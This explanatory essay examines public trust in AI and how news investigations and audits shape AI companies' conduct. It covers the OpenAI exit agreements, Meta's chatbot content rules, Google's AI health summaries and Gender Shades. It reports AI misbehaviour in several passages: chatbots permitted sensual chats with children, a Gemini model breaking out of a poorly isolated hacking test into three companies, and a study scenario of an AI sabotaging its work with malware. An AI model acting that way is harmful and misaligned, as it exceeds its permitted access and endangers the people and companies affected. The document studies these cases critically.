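Surveys can also show whether people who follow the news trust AI more or less than others. *In AI We Trust* (2023), an early study, examined how media use, political ideology and trust relate to people's attitudes towards AI. Such correlations cannot show that news changed anyone's mind, because people who already like technology may choose to read about it, and people who fear it may look for stories that confirm their fears.

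A third factor can also produce a correlation between following technology news and trusting AI when neither affects the other. Suppose 500 people enjoy technology and 500 do not, and that 60% of the first group and 30% of the second trust AI regardless of what they read. If 80% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the others follow technology news, a survey will find that 50% of followers trust AI, compared with 37.5% of non-followers, even though the news changed nobody's trust.

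A researcher who asked about enthusiasm for technology could compare equally enthusiastic people, and the gap would disappear. She can't do this for factors she didn't measure, such as whether someone works with AI or has a friend who lost a job to it. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show whether the reading or the trust came first, though an outside event could still change both. Experiments that assign news stories at random deal with these problems better.

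The Digital News Report, which has newer data, found that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust AI-generated news, while 37% of all its respondents trust news in general. The same difficulty applies here, since using chatbots may have led people to trust them, or people who already trusted them may have been more likely to start using them. The two percentages also concern different kinds of news.

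### Why an average cannot show calibration

A finding that half of the public trusts AI does not suggest that the public is cautious, neither gullible nor hostile. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 500 use a tool reliable enough to deserve their trust and 500 use one that is not. The result would be 50% if only the first group trusted their tool, and also if only the second group did.

| Who trusts the tool they use | Average trust | People whose trust fits their tool |
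|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the reliable tool, nobody with the other | 50% | 1,000 |
| Half of the people with each tool | 50% | 500 |
| Everyone with the unreliable tool, nobody with the other | 50% | 0 |

In the last case everyone is wrong, half through overtrust and half through undertrust, yet the poll result is the same as when everyone is right. Updates make this worse, because if the developers improved the unreliable tool and made the reliable one worse, and nobody noticed, the first row would turn into the last without any change in the average.

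A steady average can also hide people moving in opposite directions. Quinnipiac's 22% and 21% could mean that hardly anyone changed their mind, or that millions lost trust after a bad experience while about as many gained it after a good one.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 76% of Americans said they could trust AI information only some of the time or hardly ever, but it is unclear what they meant. Taken literally, their answers suggest they think AI is usually wrong, which would be undertrust if the tool they had in mind answers most questions correctly. Some may have meant instead that they can't tell which answers are wrong, which is a sensible reason for caution even with an accurate tool.

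To measure calibration, a pollster would have to ask about a particular product and task, for example by asking how many of 100 tax questions a named chatbot would answer correctly. Researchers would then put 100 such questions to the same version of the chatbot and compare its score with each person's estimate. They would need to repeat both steps after an update to learn whether people's estimates change with the chatbot's accuracy. The estimates would measure only belief, so researchers would also have to observe how often people check the chatbot's answers.

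### Whom people would trust to check

Most Americans want someone other than the companies to examine AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. People agree less on who could do this. In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI, a larger share than distrusted the companies, The Next Web reports. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI (2026), an AI research institute.

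Trust in news is also low. The University of Oxford reports that it has fallen to 37% across the 48 markets in the Digital News Report, the lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. Like the averages for AI, this figure doesn't show differences in what people trust. Someone who distrusts "the news" may still believe the trade magazine she has read for years, much as O'Neill's bank customer distrusts bankers but trusts her own. She may also believe a story in a paper she dislikes if it prints the company's internal documents.

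## Journalistic investigations of AI products

In the game-theory models, a news outlet judges a developer as a whole and is right a fixed share of the time. Real reporters usually establish something narrower, such as one fault on one date, and readers have to work out what it means for the product they use. Between 2024 and 2026, reporters at Vox, Reuters, The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal each exposed something about an AI company that its users were unlikely to find themselves. Some of these reports gave users much more to act on than others.

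### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticize the company or even admit that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that could be worth millions of dollars. Vox's reporter, Kelsey Piper, had seen the agreement, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post that quotes her two reports.

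Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on the social network X within days. According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, he said that the company had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it. The next Wednesday, Vox published leaked documents that made his second claim harder to believe. Business Insider describes one from April 2023, which shows that Altman signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested that he did know. But a signature proves only that he had the chance to know, since executives can sign long papers without reading them.

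The reports affected what ChatGPT's users could infer from the silence of former OpenAI employees, though they did not show how often ChatGPT's answers are wrong. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that the company is hiding a serious safety problem, and a 50% chance that a former employee would disclose such a problem. Hearing nothing should lower her estimate that there is a problem to about 11%. If the agreement cuts the chance of disclosure to 5%, hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to about 19%.

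Altman wrote that the clause had been in OpenAI's "previous exit docs", which implies that the company had already replaced them. To confirm this, an outsider would have to see what employees who left later signed, and a new agreement could again forbid those employees to show it to anyone.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", and reported on it in August 2025. Staff and contractors used the document to decide which chatbot behaviour was acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products, including the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, generate false medical information, and help users argue that Black people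 are less intelligent than white people.

A parent who read her child's messages might have caught a chatbot flirting, but she could not have known whether it had malfunctioned or was doing something Meta allowed. Developers usually want to fix malfunctions, but they have no reason to fix behaviour that their own rules permit. Willison (2025) calls documents like Meta's rules some of the best available descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave, and is frustrated that companies keep them confidential.

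Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, the company said it had removed the passages that allowed flirting after he sent questions earlier that month, so the change took less than two weeks. Senator Edward Markey's office wrote in a letter that Meta did not revise the rules until Reuters made them public. The two accounts differ by only a few days, but if Meta's is right, the reporter's questions were enough to prompt the change before the story was published.

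Parents could act on this news at once by keeping their children off Meta's chatbots, even without knowing how often the chatbots flirted. The document couldn't show that, because it recorded only what Meta allowed. Deleting a passage from the rules also doesn't change a chatbot already trained under them. To find out whether the chatbots improved, testers would have had to pose as teenagers and try the same conversations before and after the change.

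### Health advice in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above its ordinary search results. Soon after their US launch in May 2024, users shared screenshots of absurd answers, including a suggestion to put glue on pizza. Within weeks, Google announced "more than a dozen technical improvements", according to Value the Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*. The pizza answer embarrassed Google but probably endangered few people, since nearly everyone can see it is wrong.

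In January 2026, the Guardian investigated errors in Google's AI Overviews that a reader would not notice, by showing health experts the summaries given for medical questions. *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that one summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was the opposite of standard advice and could increase the risk of dying. Others listed "normal" ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that people with serious liver disease can get normal results, so even a correct range can mislead them.

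About nine days after the first findings, The Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for two searches about normal liver-test results. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* reports that neither search produced a summary when checked two days later. But Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) explains that Google had removed summaries only for the exact phrases The Guardian had flagged. A search for "lft reference range" ("lft" is short for liver function test) still produced one.

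Google kept other summaries that The Guardian had criticized. According to Edwards (2026), in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws*, the company said these summaries linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. Google added that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", which leaves open the possibility that it was inaccurate in others. A link to a good source is also a weak defence if the summary leaves out what the source says about age and sex.

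Readers could respond by scrolling past the summaries, or by comparing their test results with the range printed on the laboratory's report. Edwards mentions that some users add a swear word to their searches, which stops the summaries from appearing. Futurism reports in *Dangerous Advice* that when it asked AI Overviews whether to trust them on health, the answer cited The Guardian's investigation.

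The January checks covered only the first few days. The best later evidence comes from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and summaries appeared for 96.4% of them. Google had said in January that it shows summaries only when it is highly confident of their quality, so either its standard for confidence is low or it is often overconfident.

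For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should include and which errors it should avoid. Where they had anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained such a claim. The study did not repeat The Guardian's searches, so it can't show whether the liver summaries reappeared. Its questions were also unusually long, with a median of 31 words, and a language model graded the summaries. Even so, a rate above one in five makes it unlikely that Google solved the wider problem by removing two summaries.

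Clicking on the sources turned out to be a poor way for users to check a summary's accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them, and found that summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate. For questions they classed as high-risk, 17.6% of summaries cited no source, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

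### Gemini's test in May

On 18 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that one of Google's Gemini models had broken into the systems of three companies in May. The break-ins happened during a test of the model's hacking skills by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems for developers. Google confirmed the report the same day, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The test system was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not.

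Irregular said it had told the AI companies concerned in late July and had fixed all known problems on its side weeks before the report. Google therefore knew about seven weeks before the public did. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests. In The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security engineering at Google, says the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. She adds that Google made sure the three companies knew and worked with its partner on changes to the tests.

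Customers could do little with this news beyond asking Google for details before letting an AI agent into their own systems. Google didn't identify the model or the three companies, according to Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, so a firm that used Gemini couldn't tell whether it was using the same version. Readers also couldn't check that Irregular had fixed its tests, because they would need access to the tests to do so.

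Politicians have more power to demand answers than journalists do. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Republican Josh Hawley called for a law to make AI companies liable for hacking by their agents, and he is preparing a bill with Democrat Chris Murphy. RedState's opinion piece *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues against the idea and doubts that any such bill will pass in this Congress. Hawley was also pursuing OpenAI over a hacking incident at the company, so the hearing is poor evidence of what the Gemini story achieved.

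### What leaks, tests and interviews can find

A leaked document can show what a company decided, permitted or knew, including things that never appear in an output. Reporters could have tested Meta's chatbots for months and collected many disturbing conversations without proving that the company's rules allowed them. But most readers can't verify a leak, so they depend on the reporter's care or on the company confirming that the document is real, as Meta did. The leaker also chooses what to leave out.

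By contrast, the Guardian could test Google's product without a source inside the company, and anyone with a browser could repeat its searches, as Gizmodo did. But testing finds only faults that show up in outputs, and only if someone competent judges them. Searching would not have revealed OpenAI's exit agreements or Gemini's accident in May. Test results also depend on how the question is worded and can go out of date with the next update.

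Interviews can reveal consequences and motives. Vox spoke to former employees who stood to lose their equity. Of the sources in these four cases, they come closest to people describing harm to themselves. Reuters spoke to insiders at Meta. According to Common Dreams, two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. If the account is true, it helps explain why the company's rules were so permissive.

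Interviews miss harms that people don't know about. A patient wrongly reassured by an AI summary of liver tests may never learn that he should have seen a doctor, so he won't contact a reporter. Even someone who knows he is ill can seldom say whether the summary changed the outcome. Interviews are also a poor guide to how common a harm is, because people who had a bad experience have more reason to call a newspaper.

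A reporter investigating the imaginary invoice tool that delays payments to small suppliers would need all three methods. Suppliers could tell the reporter that their money comes late, but might not know that an AI system is involved. The reporter could test the tool with pairs of invoices that differ only in the supplier's size. If the tests reproduced the delays, a leaked document might show whether the developer intended them.

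### Striking failures and ordinary ones

Suppose a newspaper tries 500 health searches and has room to print five bad answers. If 1% of the answers are dangerous, it will find about five and print them all. If 10% are dangerous, it will find about 50 and print the worst five. Readers see much the same story either way, although one product gives dangerous answers ten times as often. Even at the 1% rate, a reporter who ran only 300 searches would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer.

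A newspaper can avoid much of this problem by reporting how many searches it tried and how it chose them. Researchers routinely report both. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, taken from a public record of real searches. They judged 97% of the AI Overviews relevant to the question, but only 11% contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor. When Google also showed a featured snippet, a passage taken from a web page, the snippet and the AI Overview were inconsistent in 33% of cases.

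Striking examples can therefore mislead readers about both the kind of fault to expect and how often it occurs. A summary that gives cancer patients the opposite of standard advice makes a better headline than one that gives a sensible answer without mentioning a doctor, but the second kind is probably far more common. The 11% figure also needs careful interpretation, since many questions about babies are harmless and need no warning.

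Defenders of striking examples usually argue that a single one can be enough, and it can be enough reason for a company to act. If a summary could lead a cancer patient to eat too little, Google should correct it, however rare such errors are. But a user deciding whether to rely on the next summary still needs to know how often summaries are wrong.

### Errors and hype

Some of the evidence against AI products has been fake. When absurd AI Overviews went viral in 2024, people also circulated fabricated screenshots, according to the Value the Markets report. Screenshots are easy to forge, but a reporter who can't reproduce one can't conclude that it is fake, because the real summary may have changed since. Reporters can protect themselves by running the search themselves and recording it.

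Outlets can also introduce mistakes when they retell another outlet's story. The Straits Times, which carried Reuters' text, called the Gemini incident the first known breakout by Google's AI. The headline of Senjo (2026), *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, changed this to the first by any AI, which is false because three other companies had already disclosed such incidents. Complex wrote that Irregular belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. This is probably wrong, since Reuters calls Irregular independent and Sabin calls it a third-party evaluator. A reader who believed Complex would think that Google had been testing itself.

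The word "escape" is disputed. Moon (2026) uses it in the headline *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, though the article's own summary blames the testing partner's misconfiguration. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, objects that a model does not escape from a test that was never properly closed. She adds that for months news coverage presented the incidents at four companies as separate breakouts, whereas Irregular now says they were all the same issue.

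Counting one fault as four can badly distort a reader's judgement. Suppose she starts with a 20% belief that AI agents are generally prone to break into systems they should leave alone, and thinks an incident of this kind is twice as likely if they are. One incident should raise her belief to 33%, and four independent ones should raise it to 80%. The right figure here is probably in between, because the incidents count only once as evidence about test environments but more than once as evidence about models, since several different models went on to attack real systems. The AI companies also benefit from an account that blames a supplier. A source gave Sabin's outlet, Axios, an account that spreads the blame more evenly, saying that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

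Journalists made some of the corrections themselves. The Next Web, where Constantin writes, had reported in August that one testing company was behind the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An official-looking account may only repeat a newspaper's findings. *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so it adds no evidence to The Guardian's.

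### Access, licences and lawsuits

Reporters often need answers from the companies they investigate, which gives those companies some control over the story. Edwards reports that Google declined to comment to The Guardian on the liver-test removals but sent The Verge a statement defending the summaries. The Guardian could publish without Google's help because its evidence was public.

The Gemini story depended much more on access. Readers have only Google's word that the model stopped when it identified where it was. A log of the test would show whether this is true, and Google and Irregular are the most likely to have one. Reporters can still compare the two companies' statements. If Google's account of the timing had been false, for instance, they could have discovered it from Irregular's statement about late July.

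Financial interests could also bias coverage, in either direction. Many publishers now sell their articles to AI companies. Vox's owner announced a partnership with OpenAI about a week after the second report on the exit agreements. Reuters had been supplying news to Meta's chatbot under a deal from October 2024, so its report on Meta's rules concerned a paying customer. The owners of The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal have agreements with OpenAI, a competitor of Google's. But The New York Times has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft since December 2023 over the use of its articles, and a damaging story about either company could help its cause.

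Publishers also compete with the products they write about. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI Overview are less likely to click on the ordinary search results, some of which lead to newspapers. The Guardian therefore stood to gain if its readers came to distrust the summaries.

News organizations reply that their reporters work separately from the people who negotiate such deals, and many disclose the deal alongside stories about the company. Reuters's very damaging report about a customer gives this reply some support. But outsiders can't see the stories that editors dropped or never assigned, so a few critical stories don't show that money has no influence. Evidence that others can check is a better safeguard for a particular finding. For example, the Guardian's commercial interest doesn't explain why Hu and colleagues, who are academics, had found safeguards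 missing two months earlier.

### Whether publication caused the change

In all four cases something changed around the time of publication. How far the reporting explains the change differs from one to another.

| What changed | Reason to credit the reporting | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit documents | Altman addressed the clause within days of Vox's first report | He called the documents "previous", so the change may have begun earlier |
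| Meta's rules on flirting | Meta says it removed the passages after Reuters' questions | A campaign group and The Wall Street Journal had already raised sexual role-play with teenagers |
| Google's liver-test summaries | Google removed them for the phrases The Guardian flagged and not for similar ones | Google did not explain the removals |
| Irregular's tests | None | Irregular says it fixed them weeks before the report |
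| Google's silence about Gemini | Google confirmed the incidents on the day of the report | Three other companies had disclosed theirs, so Google might soon have done the same |

The evidence that the newspaper's reporting led Google to remove summaries is strongest for the liver tests. Google removed the summaries for the exact searches the newspaper had cited but left the one for "lft reference range", which would probably have disappeared too if Google had simply been improving its health answers that week. That pattern is hard to explain unless someone at Google was working from the newspaper. The effect was small, however, because a differently worded search still produced a summary.

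In Meta's case, the earlier criticism may have prepared the company to act, so that Reuters' questions were only the final prompt. Or general criticism may have failed where a reporter with a copy of the actual rules succeeded, since the campaign group issued its warning in April and the passages were still there in August.

These cases are also well known partly because the companies responded. Investigations that companies ignored are easier to forget, so a list of famous ones will make journalism look more effective than it is. Suppose Google removed 30 of 100 bad summaries within a month of news reports about them. If it also removed 20 of 100 equally bad summaries that no reporter had found, the reports would account for only 10 of the 30 removals. Four success stories can't show how often companies fix faults that reporters missed, because they include no such faults.

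## Measured effects of exposure on companies and users

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers need to estimate what companies would have done without it. They can compare exposed companies with others that escaped attention, or measure the same products before and after exposure. Researchers have done one or both for face-analysis software, for workplaces in towns that lost their newspaper, and for AI assistants that answer questions about the news. Others have run experiments on readers, who may think worse of all AI systems after reading a story about one.

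### Face-analysis companies named in an audit

Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In May 2017 they ran products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++, on a set of faces roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their paper in December 2017 and published it in February 2018, naming the companies. The New York Times covered it that month.

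Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
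|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and by August 2018 each had a lower error rate and a smaller gap than either unnamed company. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them.

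It is harder to say how much the audit influenced the companies it named, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 for comparison. If Amazon's error rate was 14.4% then, it fell as much as Microsoft's did, even though the audit hadn't named Amazon. Face analysis may have been improving across the industry during those fifteen months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, but this is limited evidence of the audit's influence because the rates for lighter-skinned men were already too low to fall much.

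A ranking of only five companies also can't rule out luck by researchers' usual standard, which requires a chance of less than one in twenty. If naming made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, the three named companies would still take the top three places one time in ten. The unnamed companies had also faced some outside pressure. Kairos had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon was being criticized for promoting its face recognition to police. If that pressure had already led them to improve, the comparison understates the effect of exposure.

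IBM had results for an updated product ready when the audit came out, so public anger can't have caused the update. The prospect of public anger may have, much as Meta says it changed its chatbot rules after a reporter's questions. Private warnings might therefore work, but this case doesn't show that they would work if no publication were planned.

The measured improvement also depends on how errors are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Buolamwini and Raji found 16.97%. IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Buolamwini and Raji left out faces that the software failed to detect, so a product could do better on their measure by failing to detect difficult faces.

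Better results at guessing people's sex from photographs did not mean that the industry had fixed the problem on other tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on tasks that included judging whether two photographs show the same person. It found that some wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The results for guessing sex could help a firm choose software for that task, but not help a person judge the risk of a false match at a police station.

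### When a local newspaper closes

Newspapers may deter misconduct even without publishing a story, because managers know that a reporter could find out. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) estimated this effect by studying violations at publicly traded companies' local facilities after a local newspaper closed.

The study compares changes in violations rather than their levels. Suppose violations rise by 3% in towns that lose their newspaper and by 1.9% over the same years in towns that keep it. If violations would otherwise have risen equally in both groups, the closures account for the extra 1.1 percentage points. That assumption could be wrong, because newspapers may close where the local economy is declining, and struggling firms may commit more violations. Heese and colleagues tested this explanation, along with differences in local fraud and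 in the firms themselves, and concluded that none of them explained the result.

They found that violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. This happened within three years, according to RSM, Peter's business school in Rotterdam. The average penalty per violation therefore rose by about 14%, so most of the change seems to be in how serious the violations were. Heese says the same in Talking Biz News, and adds that if the local media make no fuss, a company can pay a penalty "without it affecting your reputation".

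These figures include only violations that an authority found. If newspapers also tip off inspectors, some violations go unrecorded after a paper closes, so the true increase is larger than 1.1%.

The result gives some support to the idea of journalism as soft regulation, but it applies only partly to AI companies. Heese's explanation depends on a regulator having already caught the company, so that newspaper coverage can add reputational damage to the fine. AI companies face fewer specific rules, and nobody keeps a comparable count of the safety tests they skip. Reporters around the world also cover the large AI companies, so the closure of one newspaper would have little effect on them.

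The imaginary developer of the invoice tool is more like the facilities in the study. It sells to small manufacturers, and perhaps only one trade magazine would ever write about it. If that magazine closed, a careless update could cost the developer nothing beyond refunds to the few customers who noticed. The study suggests that losing such coverage matters, but it doesn't show how much it matters for software.

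### Two rounds of tests on news answers

In February 2025, the BBC published a first study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union followed that October with *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For that study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and journalists assessed the answers.

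In the second round, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* describes these issues as errors in its headline, but the article reports that 31% of answers had serious problems with sources and only 20% had major errors of accuracy. An answer that states the facts correctly but credits the wrong broadcaster has a significant issue, which matters to the broadcaster, but most readers would not call it an error in the news.

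The two rounds aren't directly comparable because the second added other broadcasters, countries and languages. The EBU compares the BBC's own results across both rounds, where the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Comparing the first round's 51% with the second round's overall 45% would make the improvement look less than half as large.

Even the fall to 37% can't show that the BBC's criticism worked. Every assistant in the comparison had been in the first test, so there was no untested assistant to compare them with, and AI companies were replacing their models throughout 2025 for many other reasons. Broadcasters compete with assistants for readers, so they have an interest in finding bad results, which makes the improvement they reported more believable.

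Results also differed widely between assistants. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%, close to what the BBC found for them on its own questions. Gemini therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between the BBC's 37% and the overall 45%. Someone who knows only the overall figure will trust Gemini too much and the other assistants too little.

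These results are a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models. The broadcasters have said that monitoring must continue because AI changes so fast, and the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

### From one failed algorithm to another

Readers who hear about one failure have to guess what it means for other products. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on how people make this guess, with 3,724 participants and mostly about government benefits. In one, participants read a news article, adapted from The Verge, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care fell from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had calculated her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for Kentucky.

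On a seven-point scale, people who had read about the algorithm gave the next algorithm 5.32, while those who had read about the person gave the next person 4.84. The difference was also about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology. Scores on a test of AI knowledge didn't predict who would generalize more.

The experiments by Longoni and colleagues show that people generalize more from a failed algorithm than from a failed human. The results are often relevant to claims that bad news lowers trust in all AI, but they don't test those claims directly because every group read about a failure. Measuring how much the news itself changed opinions would have required a group that read about something else.

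The comparison with a person is also a little unfair, because neighbouring states can buy the same software but can't hire the same clerk. Some of the human versions were also hard to believe, such as one in which a single poorly trained person pushed benefit claimants across the United Kingdom into debt.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar people think algorithms are to one another. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 and that of people doing the same job at 4.46. In another experiment, some participants read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Their rating for the next algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 among participants who didn't read this. The lower rating no longer clearly differed from the rating for a person. The information should have had no effect if participants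 had simply disliked algorithms.

Participants also believed the assurance without any evidence, and a developer whose product shares its rival's faults could publish the same assurance after a scandal. Human oversight reassured them just as easily. When the next algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, participants rated a wrong calculation as less likely (4.30 instead of 5.39), although nobody had told them whether this person was good at catching errors. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also made the final decisions, and those whose AI was right about 85% of the time spent less time on each application than those whose AI was right about 75% of the time.

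One of the smaller experiments is relevant to whether a careless company's failures hurt a careful one. Participants read about a failure by an algorithm, a person or a brand, then rated another of the same kind. They generalized most from the algorithm (5.14), and less from the person (4.46) or the brand (4.21). A story that names the company may therefore do less damage to its competitors than one that attributes the failure to "AI". But most participants assumed that people had made the brand's decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react to a named company whose AI had failed.

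### All AIs and the acts of one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the comparison that Longoni and colleagues lacked. Some participants read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work to get an excuse for falling behind. Others read about one that installed ordinary software and did its job. In the second of two experiments, with 684 Americans, the assistant was called Ezal and was either an AI or a human. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general were to behave immorally.

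| Whom participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal, the AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Ezal, the human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Reading about an AI's sabotage worsened participants' view of AIs in general, while reading about a human's sabotage barely changed their view of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans in general to behave immorally. Their immorality rating for other AIs rose only about 40% as much as their rating for Ezal, the AI that committed the sabotage.

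A double standard of this kind can be reasonable. People have met thousands of humans and few AIs, so one new case should change their beliefs about humans less. A Bayesian learner who starts with an estimate of 70%, held as firmly as if she had seen 10 cases, drops to about 64% after one failure. If she had seen 1,000 cases, she would drop only to 69.9%. The difference also depended on how narrow the group was. In the first experiment, participants rated chatbot assistants or human personal assistants, and the bad act affected ratings of both groups without a significant difference.

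Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgement right after a made-up story, so the experiments provide little evidence about how long the effect lasts or whether anyone would use a chatbot differently. The story was also about malice, while most faults that reporters find in AI products are mistakes or careless decisions.

The kind of failure also affects how people judge an AI. Marginal Revolution's blog post *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes research in which people inferred too much when an AI failed at something easy for humans. Such failures make good headlines. People know not to put glue on pizza, so readers may take an AI's advice to do so as proof that it is hopeless at everything, although the mistake is little evidence of how well the same system summarizes a contract.

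### When a general loss of trust is reasonable

If news lowers trust in every product by the same amount, it makes people more cautious without making them better at telling reliable products from unreliable ones. Suppose 500 people use a reliable tool, 500 use an unreliable one, and 80% of each group trust the tool they use. Then 400 people correctly trust the reliable tool and 100 correctly distrust the unreliable one, for a total of 500 correct judgments. If a scandal cuts trust to 60% in both groups, 300 people correctly trust the reliable tool and 200 correctly distrust the unreliable one, so the total is still 500.

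General caution helps when most products are bad. If 700 of the 1,000 people use the unreliable tool, the same fall in trust raises the number who judge their tool correctly from 380 to 460. If 700 use the reliable one, the number drops from 620 to 540. So whether an indiscriminate scare helps depends on how good the products are, which the people it scares usually don't know.

There is a good reply on the readers' behalf. Companies train their models in similar ways, hire from each other and use the same suppliers, so one company's failure is evidence about the rest. Let *b* be the chance a reader gave a second product of having some fault before the news, and *s* the chance that the two companies share whatever determines it. After learning that the first product has the fault, she should put the chance for the second at

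*s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If *b* is 20% and *s* is 25%, her estimate for the second company's product doubles to 40%, while her estimate for the exposed product rises from 20% to 100%. Some loss of trust in the second company is therefore justified, but an equal loss would be justified only if she were certain that the companies were the same in this respect.

Gender Shades is a rare case in which later measurements can show whether readers were right to extend their distrust to other companies. A reader who learned in February 2018 that three products did badly on darker-skinned women could sensibly guess that Amazon's did too, and she was right, since Amazon's product still got 31.4% of those faces wrong in August. But by then it was a mistake to distrust all the companies equally, because Amazon's gap in error rates between groups was twenty times as large as Microsoft's. She could have learned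 this only from a repeated test that named the products.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests were a more mixed case. Four companies used Irregular as a testing partner and shared its faulty setup, so after the first incident a reader had reason to suspect the others. That suspicion should have extended only to companies that used Irregular, but for weeks the public didn't know who the partner was.

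### What the careful company loses

Companies respond to the difference that a story makes between them and their rivals. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, a developer gains 4 from each user who adopts and pays 0.5 for safety. Suppose a scandal is certain to expose the unsafe developers and that they face no other penalty. Safety then pays only if

4 × (share of users an unsafe developer loses − share a safe developer loses) > 0.5

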